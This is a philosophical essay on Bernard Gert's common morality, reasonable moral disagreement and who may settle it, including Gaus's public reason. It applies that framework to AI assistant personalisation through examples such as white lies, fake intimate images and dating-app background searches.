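Arras imagines that a modest tax on the richest people in the richest countries could permanently end the poverty of the roughly one billion people who live on a dollar a day or less. According to Gert, the rich would be generous to pay it but would break no moral rule by refusing. Arras asks what the poor would think of this arrangement. Gert objects that a general duty to help would bring morality into disrepute, because nobody could carry it out towards everyone. Arras replies that a limited duty could apply impartially to everybody. It would require people to prevent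 great suffering when they are in the best position to do so and the burden is not terrible or unfair.

Both men could be informed, impartial and rational in Gert's sense, so this looks like the kind of disagreement he thinks common morality permits. Yet Gert treats his own line between duties and ideals as part of the system that everyone already shares. He could make room for Arras by treating their dispute as one about how to interpret "Do your duty". He would keep his ten rules but would have to accept more disagreement about what they require.

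### One common morality or several?

Some bioethicists doubt that there is a single system for people to share. Turner (2003), in *Zones of Consensus and Zones of Conflict*, questions three assumptions:

- One common morality holds in all societies and at all times.
- People's principles and their judgments about particular cases already fit together in a fairly stable way.
- Common morality can be the basis for particular policies.

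Turner argues that these assumptions overlook the many moral traditions in societies such as the United States and Canada. In an earlier article, *Medical ethics in a multicultural society* (Turner, 2001), he criticised writers on medical ethics for paying too little attention to different understandings of birth, illness, suffering and death.

Turner's doubts apply more to some of Gert's claims than to others. Gert holds that one moral system applies to everyone and that people overwhelmingly agree about most moral matters. But he does not expect common morality to settle controversial policies, and he would expect people from different traditions to disagree about them.

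Tom Beauchamp, whose textbook with James Childress also appeals to a common morality, answered Turner and two other critics in *A Defense of the Common Morality* (2003). He argued that some justified moral norms can be universal while others are not. Even a shared norm can lead to different conclusions. Arras points out that supporters and opponents of euthanasia can both start from "Do not kill". Supporters make an exception for a competent, dying patient who asks for help, while opponents fear the results of a permissive policy. Arras concludes that the shared norm gives neither side much of an advantage. Gert can accept this, since he thinks that people who share a rule can disagree about its exceptions.

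*Consistency, common morality, and reflective equilibrium* (Brand-Ballard, 2003) explores another possibility, that common morality contradicts itself. If it does, two people could reach opposite conclusions because of an error in the system, and the remedy would be to correct it. Gert's account of weak justification does not create such a contradiction, because speed limits of 100 and 120 can both be acceptable, though they cannot each be the only acceptable limit. But there could still be a contradiction elsewhere, for example in what people believe about helping strangers, and Gert's wish to describe common morality without revising it would make that error harder to correct.

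Some defenders of common morality would no longer call it universal. They distinguish the claim that people everywhere share a morality from the claim that a group has a morality its members ought to follow, and they think nobody has established the first. Each country could then have its own common morality and base its medical ethics on it.

This would suit a national ethics committee, but it would change Gert's boundary considerably. A violation could be unjustified in one country and weakly justified in another. If a country's shared morality approved of torturing people to entertain sadists, its critics would need a standard from outside the country. Gert has such a standard because his judges do not represent any country.

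Arras asks why philosophers as able as Kant and Mill failed to notice the common morality if agreement on it is so overwhelming. Gert's comparison with grammar is a fair answer, since people who speak the same language can disagree about how to state its rules. But it supports the judgments people share about ordinary cases better than it supports the details of Gert's theory, such as his second step or his line between duties and ideals.

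### The core, the middle and the edge

Gert's critics mostly don't dispute the clearest cases, such as torturing someone for fun or tricking an elderly aunt out of her savings. A realist and a relativist disagree about why these acts are wrong, but neither has to defend them. People from many moral traditions condemn both acts, and anyone who tries to justify them soon has to invent facts or make an exception for the person who benefits. These violations form a core in which only one answer is acceptable.

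There are also clear middle cases, where people can defend more than one answer well. Examples are the Swedish policy on newborns and the choice of speed limit when each extra 10 km/h leads to ten more deaths a year. Realists may insist that one side is mistaken, but they cannot show which one by pointing to something it has overlooked.

The edge of the range is unclear, sometimes because the facts vary by degrees. Nobody can say exactly how many deaths from a higher speed limit are too many, for example. In other cases, people dispute who counts as a competent judge or which reasons a judge may use. The questions about crabs and the billion poorest people are both of this kind, and more accurate counting would not answer either of them. A person who wrongly treats an unclear case as acceptable denies the victims protection that everyone should give them. If she wrongly treats it as unacceptable,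 she condemns people, and may even punish them, for a choice that an informed, impartial and rational person could have made.

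## If a violation is weakly justified, may each person decide alone?

Some questions have two acceptable answers, but people may not each act on the one they prefer. Informed, impartial, rational people may favour a speed limit of either 100 or 120 km/h, but if every driver could choose, the road would have no limit. So reasonable disagreement about a violation is not enough to show that an AI assistant may follow each user's opinion about it. The disagreement must also be one that individuals may settle for themselves.

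A violation's being weakly justified doesn't show that each person may decide alone whether to commit it, because an act and the attempt to stop it can both be weakly justified. Suppose a country bans abortion. The ban takes away some women's freedom, which breaks Gert's fourth rule, and informed, impartial, rational people disagree about whether to publicly allow it, so the ban is weakly justified. An abortion can be weakly justified too, if it breaks the rule against killing. If weak justification gave people a right to go ahead, the woman would have a right to the abortion and the government would have a right to prevent it. Gert does not make this argument in his paper on abortion, but it follows from his definitions.

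### Why abortion goes to politics and law

Gert argues that "all of the standard positions concerning abortion are morally acceptable", including the view that women should almost never have abortions and the view that they should be free to have them at any time. He rejects the inference, which many people draw from such disagreement, that abortion is a personal matter on which nobody else should pass judgment. He thinks it is a moral matter as well as a personal one, because even a person without religious beliefs can hold that the rule against killing protects fetuses. He adds that there is no conclusive moral argument for a law that lets each pregnant woman decide.

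Gert does consider an argument for such a law. A ban on catching dolphins limits everyone's freedom, but protecting fetuses from abortion limits only the freedom of pregnant women. Other people are already forbidden to harm a fetus that a woman wants to keep, because that would harm her. Gert finds it "somewhat odd" to protect a fetus from the person closest to it, and he sees why someone might think strangers should not restrict her freedom. But he does not think the argument is decisive, because a rational person may still value the life of a future moral agent as much as that freedom.

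Neither letting each woman decide about abortion nor banning it is neutral, because each policy gives one side what it wants. Someone who thinks the rule against killing fully protects fetuses would object to leaving the choice to individuals, just as she would object to letting people decide for themselves whether the rule protects their neighbours.

Players in a pick-up game who cannot agree about a call may flip a coin, ask a passer-by or stop playing. People who face a private moral question without a single right answer may ask a friend for advice. A society cannot deal with abortion in these ways, because it has to decide whether to allow abortions and in what circumstances. Gert therefore leaves it to politics and law to decide what people may do, and he takes the continuing debate as evidence that the moral question stays open.

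Gert thought that Mary Anne Warren, who argued that a fetus is not a person, seemed to assume that the law should not prohibit an act if people legitimately disagree about whether it is immoral. He replies that this would rule out laws on any morally controversial subject. People disagree about whether the moral rules protect animals at all, for example, but it does not follow that there should be no laws against cruelty to animals.

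This reply defeats the general principle, but Warren's supporters could still defend a more modest one, that disagreement places the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. Gert can accept that a law that restricts freedom needs a justification, since it breaks a moral rule. But if Warren's supporters demand a justification that every impartial, rational person would accept, they return to the principle he has refuted, because hardly any law could meet that demand.

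### What a vote can settle

Gert thinks his account supports democracy better than its rivals do. He links Plato's belief that every moral question has one correct answer to Plato's wish for a philosopher king. If political questions always had one right answer, the people most likely to know it should make the decisions. When there are several acceptable answers, it is more fitting for all citizens to take part.

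He goes too far in saying that only a theory like his supports democracy. Someone who believes moral questions have only one right answer could still prefer elections because rulers abuse power, or because nobody can reliably pick out the wisest people. But his account explains why citizens who lose a vote can respect the result without concluding that they were wrong, because the vote only chooses among acceptable policies and does not make the winner the best of them.

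*Public Moral Discourse*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, makes a similar distinction. People can reasonably use majority rule to decide whether to spend public money on parks or on medical research. But it would be odd for a commission to announce that it had found, by six votes to five, that patients have a moral right to forgo life-sustaining treatment. A hospital could vote on which of several acceptable policies to follow, but the vote could not give patients a moral right they didn't already have.

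The losing side may keep trying to change the policy. Gert allows both sides in the abortion debate to use any morally acceptable means of persuading courts and legislatures, but not to break moral rules without justification in order to win. He also thinks impartial people on both sides should support sex education and contraception if these reduce unwanted pregnancies without causing serious harm, because neither breaks a moral rule.

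It is less clear whether the two sides should also move towards a middle position. Hallgarth thinks people compromise more readily once they accept that a controversial case has more than one acceptable solution, because they no longer feel they are giving up their integrity. May (2005), in *Principled Compromise and Abortion controversy*, is sceptical. He defines a moral compromise as accepting a position one considers morally inferior because other people disagree. He argues that there is no principled reason to seek such a compromise on abortion, and probably none on any political question. This is a stronger objection to Hallgarth's hope for compromise than to Gert's theory, because under Gert's theory a campaigner can go on asking for exactly the law she thinks best, provided she admits that other people's preferred laws may be acceptable too.

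### Punishing people who had a justification

Gert's statement of the moral attitude allows society to punish weakly justified violations, and his list of morally relevant features helps to explain how. Punishment needs its own justification because it usually breaks a moral rule by taking away someone's money or freedom. The seventh question on Gert's list, in Hallgarth's fuller wording, asks whether the act punishes somebody for breaking a rule "unjustifiably or with only a weak justification". A weakly justified violation can therefore count in favour of punishing the person who committed it. The sixth question, about preventing violations, has a similar clause. Neither question covers strongly justified violations, such as breaking a trivial promise to save a life.

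Hallgarth recalls getting tickets for breaking the 55-mile-an-hour speed limit in the empty Texas countryside. He and many conscientious people he knew thought it was a bad law, but he does not dispute that a government must be able to enforce unpopular laws.

Gert says that society *may* punish weakly justified violations, not that it should. The size of the penalty also needs a justification. Hallgarth thinks prison may be a suitable punishment for activists who drive iron spikes into trees to stop logging, because the spikes could maim or kill loggers. He thinks those who obstruct the work in less dangerous ways probably deserve less.

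A law also changes the moral position of people who disagree with it, because "Obey the law" is one of the ten rules. A driver who goes at 120 km/h on an empty road may break no rule until the country sets a lower speed limit, but after that he needs a justification. Gert holds that illegally copying software for a friend is immoral, and *Bernard Gert's 'Morality' and Its Application to Computer Ethics* (2002) defends him against several objections. Even a copier with sensible doubts about copyright law has to ask whether he would want everyone to know that people may break laws to do their friends favours.

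### Borrowing somebody else's justification

Even if some informed, impartial, rational people would publicly allow a violation, it does not follow that everybody may commit it. Someone who commits it without being one of those people would be acting with what Gert calls arrogance.

Anna and Ben both exceed the speed limit by 10 km/h on an empty road. Anna thinks the limit is too strict and would be willing for everyone to know that drivers may exceed it there. Ben thinks the limit is right but is late for dinner. They drive at the same speed on the same road and create the same danger, and the police may fine both of them. Only Ben is arrogant, because he excuses himself from a rule that he relies on other drivers to keep. He cannot defend himself by pointing out that reasonable people such as Anna would allow what he did, because he rejects their view about speed limits.

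In *Moral Arrogance and Moral Theories*, Gert uses "arrogance" for a different fault, that of people who insist that only their own answer about abortion is acceptable. An opponent of abortion can be arrogant in this way while making no exceptions for herself.

### What Gert leaves to individuals

Gert gives people most freedom where they break no moral rule. For example, someone who uses contraception does not need to show that she would publicly allow it. People can also choose which moral ideals to pursue, for whose benefit and how often. Gert thinks a person who never acts on any ideal is not morally good but need not be immoral.

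He gives the example of a car salesman who believes that his company's advertisements are false. The salesman may not repeat the claims to sell a car, because that would be deception. Exposing them would be good, but morality does not require it, and it may have serious consequences for him. Two salesmen who agree about everything can therefore make different choices about exposing the claims without either doing wrong, so this freedom does not depend on an unresolvable disagreement.

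People can also rank harms for themselves when the choice mainly affects their own lives. Gert suspects that a dying patient's choice between an earlier death and further suffering may not be a moral decision. But whether to legalise physician-assisted suicide is clearly a moral matter, because the legislature has to weigh death against suffering on behalf of other patients, who may disagree.

### Different duties for different groups

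Groups can adopt standards of their own, a middle course between individual choice and a single law for a whole society. Gert describes professional ethics in this way. A profession cannot exempt its members from common morality, but it can give them duties that other people do not have. If a company pollutes a water supply, a geologist who works there must act to stop it, because the matter is within his expertise. Another employee who speaks up is following a moral ideal, and would normally do nothing wrong by staying silent.

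Gert holds, as he did about the getaway driver, that no one has a duty to do what all informed, impartial, rational people would consider morally unacceptable. So a cigarette company's scientists have no duty to make its product more addictive, even if their contracts require it.

A duty can, however, settle what someone should do where impartial people disagree. Some people think killing is acceptable only when it is necessary to prevent more killing. Gert calls this view plausible but controversial, and concludes that a government employee can have a duty to carry out a death sentence. The executioner is still bound by the moral rules, but special duties are among the morally relevant features, so an execution is a different kind of act from a private killing.

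A group's decision can give its members a duty without deciding for them what they would publicly allow. Suppose the executioner thinks the death penalty is wrong and would not publicly allow it. His country has settled which acceptable policy to follow, but his role does not exempt him from Gert's test of arrogance. The consistent course would be to resign, or to refuse and accept the consequences.

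### One rule from a set of acceptable rules

The political philosopher Gerald Gaus treats a range of acceptable rules as a reason to settle on one of them. *The Order of Public Reason* (2011) is about social morality, the rules that people demand others follow and resent others for breaking. Gaus asks how anyone can make such demands of people who are equally free and reasonably disagree about values.

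Gaus explains in *Précis*, his summary of the book, that a rule qualifies only if everyone has reason to accept its authority. To find such rules, he imagines somewhat idealised versions of real people, who reason well but keep their own values. They compare proposed rules, and each may judge that a rule is not worth having. The rules that all of them have some reason to accept form Gaus's "socially eligible set". He then narrows this to an "optimal eligible set" of rules that they all prefer to having no rule on the matter.

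Several rules usually remain. Gaus describes the choice among them as an impure coordination game, in which everyone wants to follow the same rule as the others but people disagree about which rule is best. Suppose Clara thinks people should keep whatever a friend tells them secret unless the friend says otherwise. David thinks they may repeat it unless the friend asks for secrecy. Both could accept either rule, but if they follow different ones, Clara will tell David things she expects him to keep secret, and he will repeat them. The illustrative numbers below show how good each result is for each person.

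| | David follows "secret unless released" | David follows "free unless secret" |
|---|---|---|
| Clara follows "secret unless released" | Clara 3, David 2 | Clara 0, David 0 |
| Clara follows "free unless secret" | Clara 0, David 0 | Clara 2, David 3 |

If Clara and David already follow the same rule, neither gains by switching alone, even if one of them prefers the other rule. In a large group, a rule also becomes more attractive as more people follow it. Let *p* be the share of people who follow Clara's rule. If David deals with people at random, he can expect 2*p* from following her rule and 3(1 − *p*) from following his own. Her rule is better for him when 2*p* > 3(1 − *p*), which means when *p* is above 60 percent. A small lead can therefore grow until everybody follows one rule, without a vote or anyone showing that it is the best.

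Gaus thinks that once people converge on a rule, only that rule has moral authority in their society. In *On Theorizing about Public Reason*, Gaus (2013) compares the other eligible rules to blueprints, which nobody can live in, however good they are. He argues that if every rule people could endorse were already binding, they would have many conflicting rules and could not rely on one another.

Gaus's set is narrower than Gert's range of acceptable answers. Gert counts a violation as weakly justified if only some qualified judges would allow it, but Gaus admits a rule only if everybody prefers it to having no rule. Most people would probably rather have any of Gert's three speed limits than no limit, so all three could qualify. A complete ban on abortion probably could not, because many people would rather have no rule than that one. Gert lets a legislature choose such a ban, but under Gaus's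 test the ban would have no moral authority. Gaus also thinks state coercion always has drawbacks that need justifying, and he expects a good political order to use it sparingly.

Gaus demands universal acceptance partly because he thinks it makes sense to resent people for breaking a rule only if they had sufficient reason, by their own standards, to accept it. In *Public Justification and the Reactive Attitudes*, Taylor objects that it was often appropriate to resent conscientious SS officers, even those who would still have rejected the relevant rules after careful reasoning. Gaus discusses the similar case of the Nazi minister Joseph Goebbels. He doubts that anyone can rationalise such evil so easily, but he accepts that if Goebbels really could not have seen that he was doing wrong, others could lock him up but not hold him morally responsible.

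Gert does not need to settle what Goebbels could have seen, because no informed, impartial, rational person would publicly allow the murders. Gert's theory therefore gives a firmer account than Gaus's of what everybody must not do. Gaus better explains why people should often follow the same rule even where several would be acceptable.

Gaus also explains that societies can reduce disagreement by giving each person what he calls jurisdictional rights, or control over certain matters. Within her own sphere, each person decides according to her own values. These rights are still shared rules, because a person can make her own choice only if others know that they must not interfere.

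### Who should decide

Gert does not list the disagreements that individuals may settle for themselves, but his premises and Gaus's support some conditions for letting them do so. Individual choice is easiest to defend when any harm falls on the person who chooses or on somebody who accepts it. Two friends who want honest opinions about their haircuts can give them while two others spare each other's feelings, and neither pair imposes its practice on the other. Gert includes the wishes of the person who might be harmed among his morally relevant features.

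People also have to be able to live by different answers at the same time. Clara's family and David's office can have different rules about secrets if everyone knows which rule applies where. Drivers on the same road need the same speed limit, though drivers in another country can have a different one. How many people must share a decision depends on how many rely on one another to follow it.

The case for a common decision is stronger when a possible victim has not agreed to the harm, especially when people disagree about whether the moral rules protect that victim at all. If each person decided alone, anyone who thought a fetus or a dolphin unprotected could harm it. A vote does not guarantee it fair treatment either, since it cannot vote. But a public decision at least allows those who want to protect it to argue for a rule that binds everyone.

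If a legitimate law or professional duty already settles the matter, a person who departs from it needs a justification for the departure too. Even if nothing has settled it, she may break a moral rule only in a way she would publicly allow.

These conditions can conflict. Gert thinks that where a society has no settled convention, people may have an unresolvable disagreement about whether stopping life-preserving treatment counts as killing. A patient who asks a doctor to switch off a ventilator accepts the result, which is a reason to let the two of them decide. But if each doctor followed her own view, patients could not know whether their doctor would agree until they met her. A hospital or country can announce a single policy, so that patients know what to expect before they are ill.

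## How would Gert's classes sort the behaviour of an AI assistant?

Researchers have used Gert's ten rules in work on AI, but mostly as a checklist. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) drew on them to generate MoralChoice, a set of dilemmas for testing language models, each with a context and two possible actions. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) still uses that set. *MoVa* (2025) gives a language model two actions and has it mark, with a 1 or a 0, whether each action breaks each of the ten rules. Marking violations this way answers only one of Gert's ten questions about an act. A 1 beside "Do not deceive" doesn't show whether the deception is justified or whether an assistant should help with it.

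James Moor, Gert's colleague at Dartmouth, came closer to a sorting method. His *Just consequentialism and computing* (1999) applied Gert's test to computing policies, from laws to informal guidelines on computer use. He concluded that all rational, impartial people would regard some policies as just and others as unjust, and that the rest would remain in dispute. For example, a company that secretly puts defective chips in its products fails the test because nobody would want every manufacturer to be free to do this, while a householder whose alarm system reports intruders to the police passes.

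Moor rejected only the policies that every such person would regard as unjust. He let people choose among the rest by comparing their benefits. In his sailing analogy, everyone must avoid the reef, but one sailor wants the fastest course and another wants to see an island. He did not ask whether a disputed policy may differ from one computer user to the next, the question personalisation raises. The procedure below extends Gert's premises to that question. Neither Gert nor Moor published this procedure or its verdicts on AI requests.

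### Four steps

Gert's rules apply to beings whom people hold responsible for their actions. Whether an AI system could ever be one of them makes little difference here, because people already hold both the user who makes a request and the company that decides what the assistant will do responsible. An assistant's answer seldom hurts anyone by itself. But Gert's rules also prohibit acts that significantly increase the probability of a harm, so a company can break a rule by supplying dangerous help.

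A company could sort requests as follows:

1. Does the assistant's answer, or what the user plans to do with it, break a moral rule? If not, users may have it however they like. This is free personalisation.
2. If it does, who would suffer: the user, a third party or people in general?
3. Has that person agreed to it, and is it for their benefit? If so, all the judges would publicly allow it, and the assistant may do it for anyone in the same position. This is a uniform permission.
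4. If not, would all, some or none of the fully informed, impartial, rational judges publicly allow this kind of violation? If all would, the result is again a uniform permission. If none would, the assistant should refuse everyone, which is a uniform refusal. If some would and others would not, the request is in a contested zone.

A uniform permission does not oblige a company to help. Gert doesn't usually count a failure to help as a violation, so a company that sells a homework tutor may have it refuse to write love letters, unless the company has promised otherwise. For the same reason, users can usually ask for more restraint than other people want. An assistant breaks no rule if it never writes white lies for a user who asks it not to.

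The sorting stops at the contested zone, since a violation's being weakly justified does not show that each user may decide about it alone.

### What a user's consent changes

Suppose a novelist asks an assistant to be brutal about her first chapter. It tells her that the dialogue is wooden and the opening is dull, which hurts her. Sending the same words to someone who had only asked for a spelling check would be cruel. Both replies cause pain, but they are different kinds of act because the two people want different things.

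Gert said everyone agrees that breaking a rule towards someone "with their consent and for their benefit" is completely justified. He was talking about doctors and patients, but the harsh critique is also given with the novelist's consent and for the novelist's benefit, so defending it doesn't require an appeal to reasonable disagreement. The assistant treats the two writers differently but follows one rule for both, which is to give blunt criticism to people who want it. A judge who would hate to receive such criticism can still be willing for everyone to know that people may have it if they ask.

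Many other differences between users work the same way. One person may want an assistant to lock her out of a word game after midnight, which takes away some of her freedom. Another may want it to play a murder suspect and lie to him. Either act would need a justification if the user hadn't asked for it.

Consent has limits, however, because a person consents to someone doing something to her under a certain description, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. The novelist agreed to criticism of her chapter, but not to remarks about her intelligence. Likewise, a user who turns on a setting called "personalised answers" has not agreed to flattery designed to keep him talking.

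She can also consent only to what happens to herself. If she asks for a cruel public review of a rival's novel, the review could hurt the rival's feelings, and he has not agreed to it. Her liking for harsh criticism doesn't help to justify the review.

Gert's claim that everyone agrees also covers only acts that benefit the person. A man who asks an assistant to keep telling him that he is worthless has consented, but it is hard to see how this benefits him, so his request goes on to the fourth step. Some judges may regard it as his own business if he is calm and enjoys being insulted, while others will not. If he is in despair, probably no judge would allow it.

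Personalisation is harder to defend when the assistant infers what users want than when they ask for it. Suppose an assistant guesses from people's writing that they would welcome blunt criticism, and is right nine times out of ten. The assistant still hurts one person in ten, who never asked for blunt criticism. It also has a morally better alternative, which is to ask first.

### Four requests

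**Tone and length.** If one user wants short, informal answers and another wants long, formal ones, the assistant can satisfy both, because neither style breaks a moral rule. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) reaches the same conclusion on different grounds. It would personalise behaviour that mainly affects the user, such as style and tone, but keep behaviour with external effects the same for everyone and add safeguards on sensitive topics.

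Gert's premises give a narrower reason for uniformity. Almost everything people write with an assistant, including wedding invitations, affects somebody else, but most of it breaks no moral rule. However, a style preference can matter morally. If a user who likes one-word answers asks whether two medicines are safe together, "Yes" may be dangerously misleading when the true answer is "Yes, unless you have kidney disease". The assistant can keep the answer short but shouldn't leave out the exception.

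Tone can also affect people other than the user. Gert asks whether talking in a way that one knows will upset many people breaks the rule against causing pain, and he allows that interpretations may differ. This question doesn't arise when an assistant swears in a private chat at the user's request, but it might if the assistant puts swearing in a speech that the user will give at a funeral.

**A polite untruth in a thank-you note.** A user has received an ugly vase from a colleague and given it to a charity shop. He asks for a note saying that he loves it and keeps it on his desk. The note would deceive the colleague, who hasn't agreed to that. She will believe the sentence about the desk, whereas she might take "Thank you for the lovely present" as a courtesy, and people could reasonably deny that a note saying only that would deceive her.

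Judges will allow or reject this lie depending on whether they expect trust to survive such lies, so the request is in the contested zone. There is a fair case for leaving the choice to the user, because the harm is small and people with different views about white lies can live and work together. However, the colleague has not accepted the risk.

An assistant also makes the lie less necessary. A person who is stuck for words may think he must either hurt his colleague or lie to her, but an assistant can quickly write a warm and truthful note about how kind she was to think of him. If that would please her as much as the lie, there is a morally better alternative, and a judge who would have allowed the lie from someone in a hurry may no longer allow it. Some weakly justified violations may become unjustified because an assistant makes better options easy to find.

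**Information about assisted dying.** A user whose mother has a terminal illness asks what the law allows. The answer should depend on where the mother lives because laws differ, but that is a matter of accuracy, not moral preference. Two people who ask about the same country should get the same facts, whatever they think about assisted dying.

Gert thinks impartial people disagree about whether to legalise physician-assisted suicide, but explaining the law accurately does not usually break a moral rule. He thinks leaving out facts can do damage. A group of philosophers submitted a brief on the subject to the United States Supreme Court, and Gert called it "an embarrassment" because it never mentioned that patients can already refuse life-prolonging treatment.

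Gert also distinguishes staying silent from deceiving. A company may have its assistant decline to discuss the subject, provided the assistant says so openly. But the assistant must not tell the daughter that her mother has no legal options when there are some. The company has less freedom to stay silent if it offers the assistant as a medical adviser. Doctors have a duty to tell patients their diagnosis, so Gert counts withholding it as deception.

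The answer changes if the person asking seems likely to take his own life. Gert thinks a doctor may be justified in withholding the truth, or even in lying, when a patient is at serious risk of suicide. The emergency makes it a different kind of case, so the assistant should help the person to safety instead of answering the question as asked. It should do this for everyone in the same danger, including users who have chosen a setting for frank answers. If a country makes it illegal to provide some of this information, the ninth rule, "Obey the law", gives the company a reason to answer differently there.

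**A fake sexual image of a real person.** A user asks for a realistic nude image of a woman he works with. She would be the victim, so his wishes do not justify making it. She would probably suffer humiliation and fear, and if he passed the image off as genuine, he would deceive everyone who saw it. No impartial person would want everyone to know that people may make such images of anyone they choose, so the assistant should refuse every user who asks for one.

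The user may promise that nobody else will ever see the image. Moor considered a similar excuse in *Towards a Theory of Privacy in the Information Age* (1997). He imagined an eavesdropper, Tom, who secretly films someone's life for his own amusement, never shares the footage and never uses it against the person. Moor thought Tom still violates the person's security. Gert's second step leads to the same conclusion without assuming that Tom or the user does any damage on this occasion. If everyone knew that people were allowed to make secret sexual images of others as long as they kept them private, everyone would have to live with the suspicion that such images of them existed, and some of the images would leak.

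An adult who asks for such an image of herself is making a different kind of request. But anyone can claim to be the woman in a photograph, and a company that cannot check the claim has to consider what impostors would do.

### One policy for millions of conversations

A person deciding whether to tell a white lie has to imagine what would happen if everyone knew that people may tell such lies. An AI company has less to imagine, because an assistant that writes a false excuse for one user will write one for nearly everybody who asks in the same way, and users soon learn what it will do. When a company settles how its assistant responds to a type of request, it comes close to publicly allowing a kind of act. Moor thought people could treat any action as an instance of a policy, and with an AI assistant the policy usually exists before the action.

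The number of conversations affects the answers to some of Gert's ten questions. Suppose one in 100,000 requests of a certain type leads to serious harm. A single user who makes such a request can reasonably expect nothing bad to happen. A company whose assistant grants ten million of them should expect about 100 people to be seriously harmed. It does not intend this, but it acts knowingly in the sense of Gert's ninth question, even if it can't tell who will be harmed.

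The company also has to judge a wider kind of act than the user does. A user knows why he wants something, but the assistant has only his words and some context. A stalker can type the same words as a worried parent, so the company cannot reliably help only the honest users. It can help everyone whose request looks the same, refuse them all, or offer something safer. The judges therefore have to ask whether they would publicly allow help to everyone who sends such a request, including people who lie about their reasons.

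Scale could also settle some disagreements that rest on unverifiable beliefs about how people would behave. A company can count how many users start asking for false excuses once they learn that its assistant writes them. Measuring whether the people who receive the excuses become less trusting would be much harder.

A company's policy still differs from publicly allowing an act in that the company can keep it secret. If the company would be unwilling to publish the policy, it has strong reason to suspect that the policy fails Gert's test. Moor's principles for protecting privacy require that the rules be "clear and known to the persons affected by them". For an AI assistant, those persons include third parties who have never used it.

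The argument from scale should not turn into the test that Gert rejected in Kant, which asks what would happen if everyone actually acted the same way. If every visitor to a city asked an assistant for the best restaurant and went there the same night, few would get a table. That may be a reason for the assistant to recommend different restaurants to different visitors, but it is no reason to prohibit them from asking.

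A company also cannot defend a policy by pointing out that users would get the same help from a competitor. This may be true, and refusing may therefore prevent little harm. But the judges are deciding whether they would want everyone to know that any company, including the competitor, may provide such help.

### A dossier on a first date

Nina has arranged a first date with Leo, whom she met on a dating app. She gives an assistant his full name, his photograph and his town, and asks it to find everything public about him. The assistant could find his employer, his home address, the times he goes to the gym, the names of his relatives and any court records within a few minutes.

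**Does this break a rule?** Although all the information in the dossier is public, collecting it can change what people can do with it, which is a reason not to stop at the first step and treat the dossier as a matter of taste. Moor observed that his local telephone book had always been public but was hard to find outside his part of New Hampshire, until the internet let anyone in the world look up his number, his wife's name and a map of his neighbourhood. He did not regard this as a breach of privacy, but as an example of how computers can make public information much more accessible. Nissenbaum (1998), in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, called the wider issue "the problem of privacy in public" and described growing resentment of the routine recording and analysis of people's ordinary public lives.

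Moor also argued that privacy belongs to situations, not to pieces of information. A tax official does nothing wrong by processing a film star's tax return, but he invades the star's privacy if he looks at it again after hours out of curiosity, even though he learns nothing new. Similarly, Leo's neighbours may know when he goes to the gym without harming him, but a list of his movements is dangerous in the hands of an angry stranger.

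Some judges might say that the dossier itself breaks Gert's fourth rule, which protects "freedom from being acted upon". Others would find this far-fetched. Whether or not they agree, the company must justify a policy of giving dossiers to anyone who asks, because the policy will clearly make stalking more likely.

**Who would suffer, and has he agreed?** Leo is at risk. By using a dating app, he probably accepts that Nina will look him up, but not that she will receive a timetable of his week. Nina's consent is irrelevant to this risk.

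**Would the judges publicly allow it?** Moor discussed a similar case from 1990, when the software company Lotus planned to sell a database of the names, addresses, incomes and buying habits of 120 million Americans, then dropped the plan after a public outcry. Moor argued that even if one such product did no lasting damage, allowing it would let anyone else take similar risks with people's information whenever the benefits looked large enough. He thought no rational, impartial person would accept this.

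Moor was probably too confident, since people-search websites now sell similar profiles and some customers find them useful. A dossier on a date may also prevent an assault, a benefit that marketing lacks. The judges have to compare the two risks, much as they compared deaths and freedom in Gert's speed-limit case.

The following table uses invented numbers to show what might happen per million requests like Nina's, compared with a policy of giving only general advice, such as meeting in a public place. Each row includes everything in the rows above it, and the last column shows whether the judges would allow the step that row adds.

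| What the assistant provides | Assaults avoided | Stalking cases enabled | Would the judges allow this step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety advice | 0 | 0 | Starting point |
| Identity check and convictions for violence | 50 | 2 | All would |
| Employer and social media accounts | 70 | 12 | Some would |
| Home address, daily routine and relatives | 75 | 52 | None would |

The verdicts depend on how the judges weigh the two harms. Let *k* be the number of assaults that a judge considers as bad as one case of stalking. She will allow a step if it avoids more than *k* assaults for each extra stalking case. Suppose that *k* is between 1/4 and 10 for every informed, impartial, rational judge, a range that is also invented.

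The identity check avoids 25 assaults for each stalking case it enables, so even a judge whose *k* is 10 would allow it. Adding the employer and social media accounts avoids 20 more assaults and enables 10 more stalking cases, a ratio of 2. A judge whose *k* is 1 would allow this and one whose *k* is 5 would not, although they agree about every number in the table. The last step avoids 5 more assaults but enables 40 more stalking cases, a ratio of 1/8, which is too low for any of the judges.

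If the company considered only the full dossier and general advice, the judges would disagree about which is better, because the dossier avoids 75 assaults but enables 52 stalking cases, a ratio of about 1.4. The company might conclude that this is a reasonable moral disagreement and add a setting for it. But none of the judges would choose the full dossier over the option in the third row, which provides nearly as much safety with far less stalking. Asking Gert's eighth question, about better alternatives, removes the disagreement, which arose only because the other options were left out.

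The agreement about the identity check is fragile too. The table leaves out the privacy lost by people whom nobody stalks, and a judge who values privacy highly might object to the check for that reason. It also leaves out mistakes. If the assistant confused one person in 1,000 with a violent namesake, it would falsely describe 1,000 people per million as violent while avoiding 50 assaults. Many judges would then reject the check, at least until the assistant reported a conviction only when it could confirm the person's identity. A company would also struggle to collect the real numbers, because nobody records the assaults that the check prevents.

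If convictions are public but people on dating apps don't expect matches to see them, showing them to Nina is an exception to normal practice. Moor thought a breach of privacy is justified only if it will very probably prevent so much more harm than it causes that an impartial person would permit it in all morally similar situations. In his example, a hospital learns from a patient's genetic test that her adult children need treatment, and tells them even though the original agreement did not cover this. He added that the exception should then become a public part of the rules. By the same principle, dating-app users should know in advance that an assistant may reveal a conviction for violence.

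Leo's consent would make the case simpler. A dating app could offer a mutual check, in which Nina and Leo both agree to confirm their identities and share any convictions. Each would then have accepted the risk for their own benefit, so no one would need to estimate *k*. If Leo declined, Nina could decide whether to meet him. A mutual check is also a better alternative to a secret search where it is available, though it wouldn't help someone whose date uses no such app.

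**Why one person's protection should not depend on another's settings.** An assistant could have a setting for how much it reveals about other people. Nina might choose the cautious option, while Victor, who wants to find a woman who has blocked him, chooses the permissive one. Nina's choice would not protect the woman from Victor. People who intend harm have the most reason to choose the permissive option, so the setting would protect others least when they most need it.

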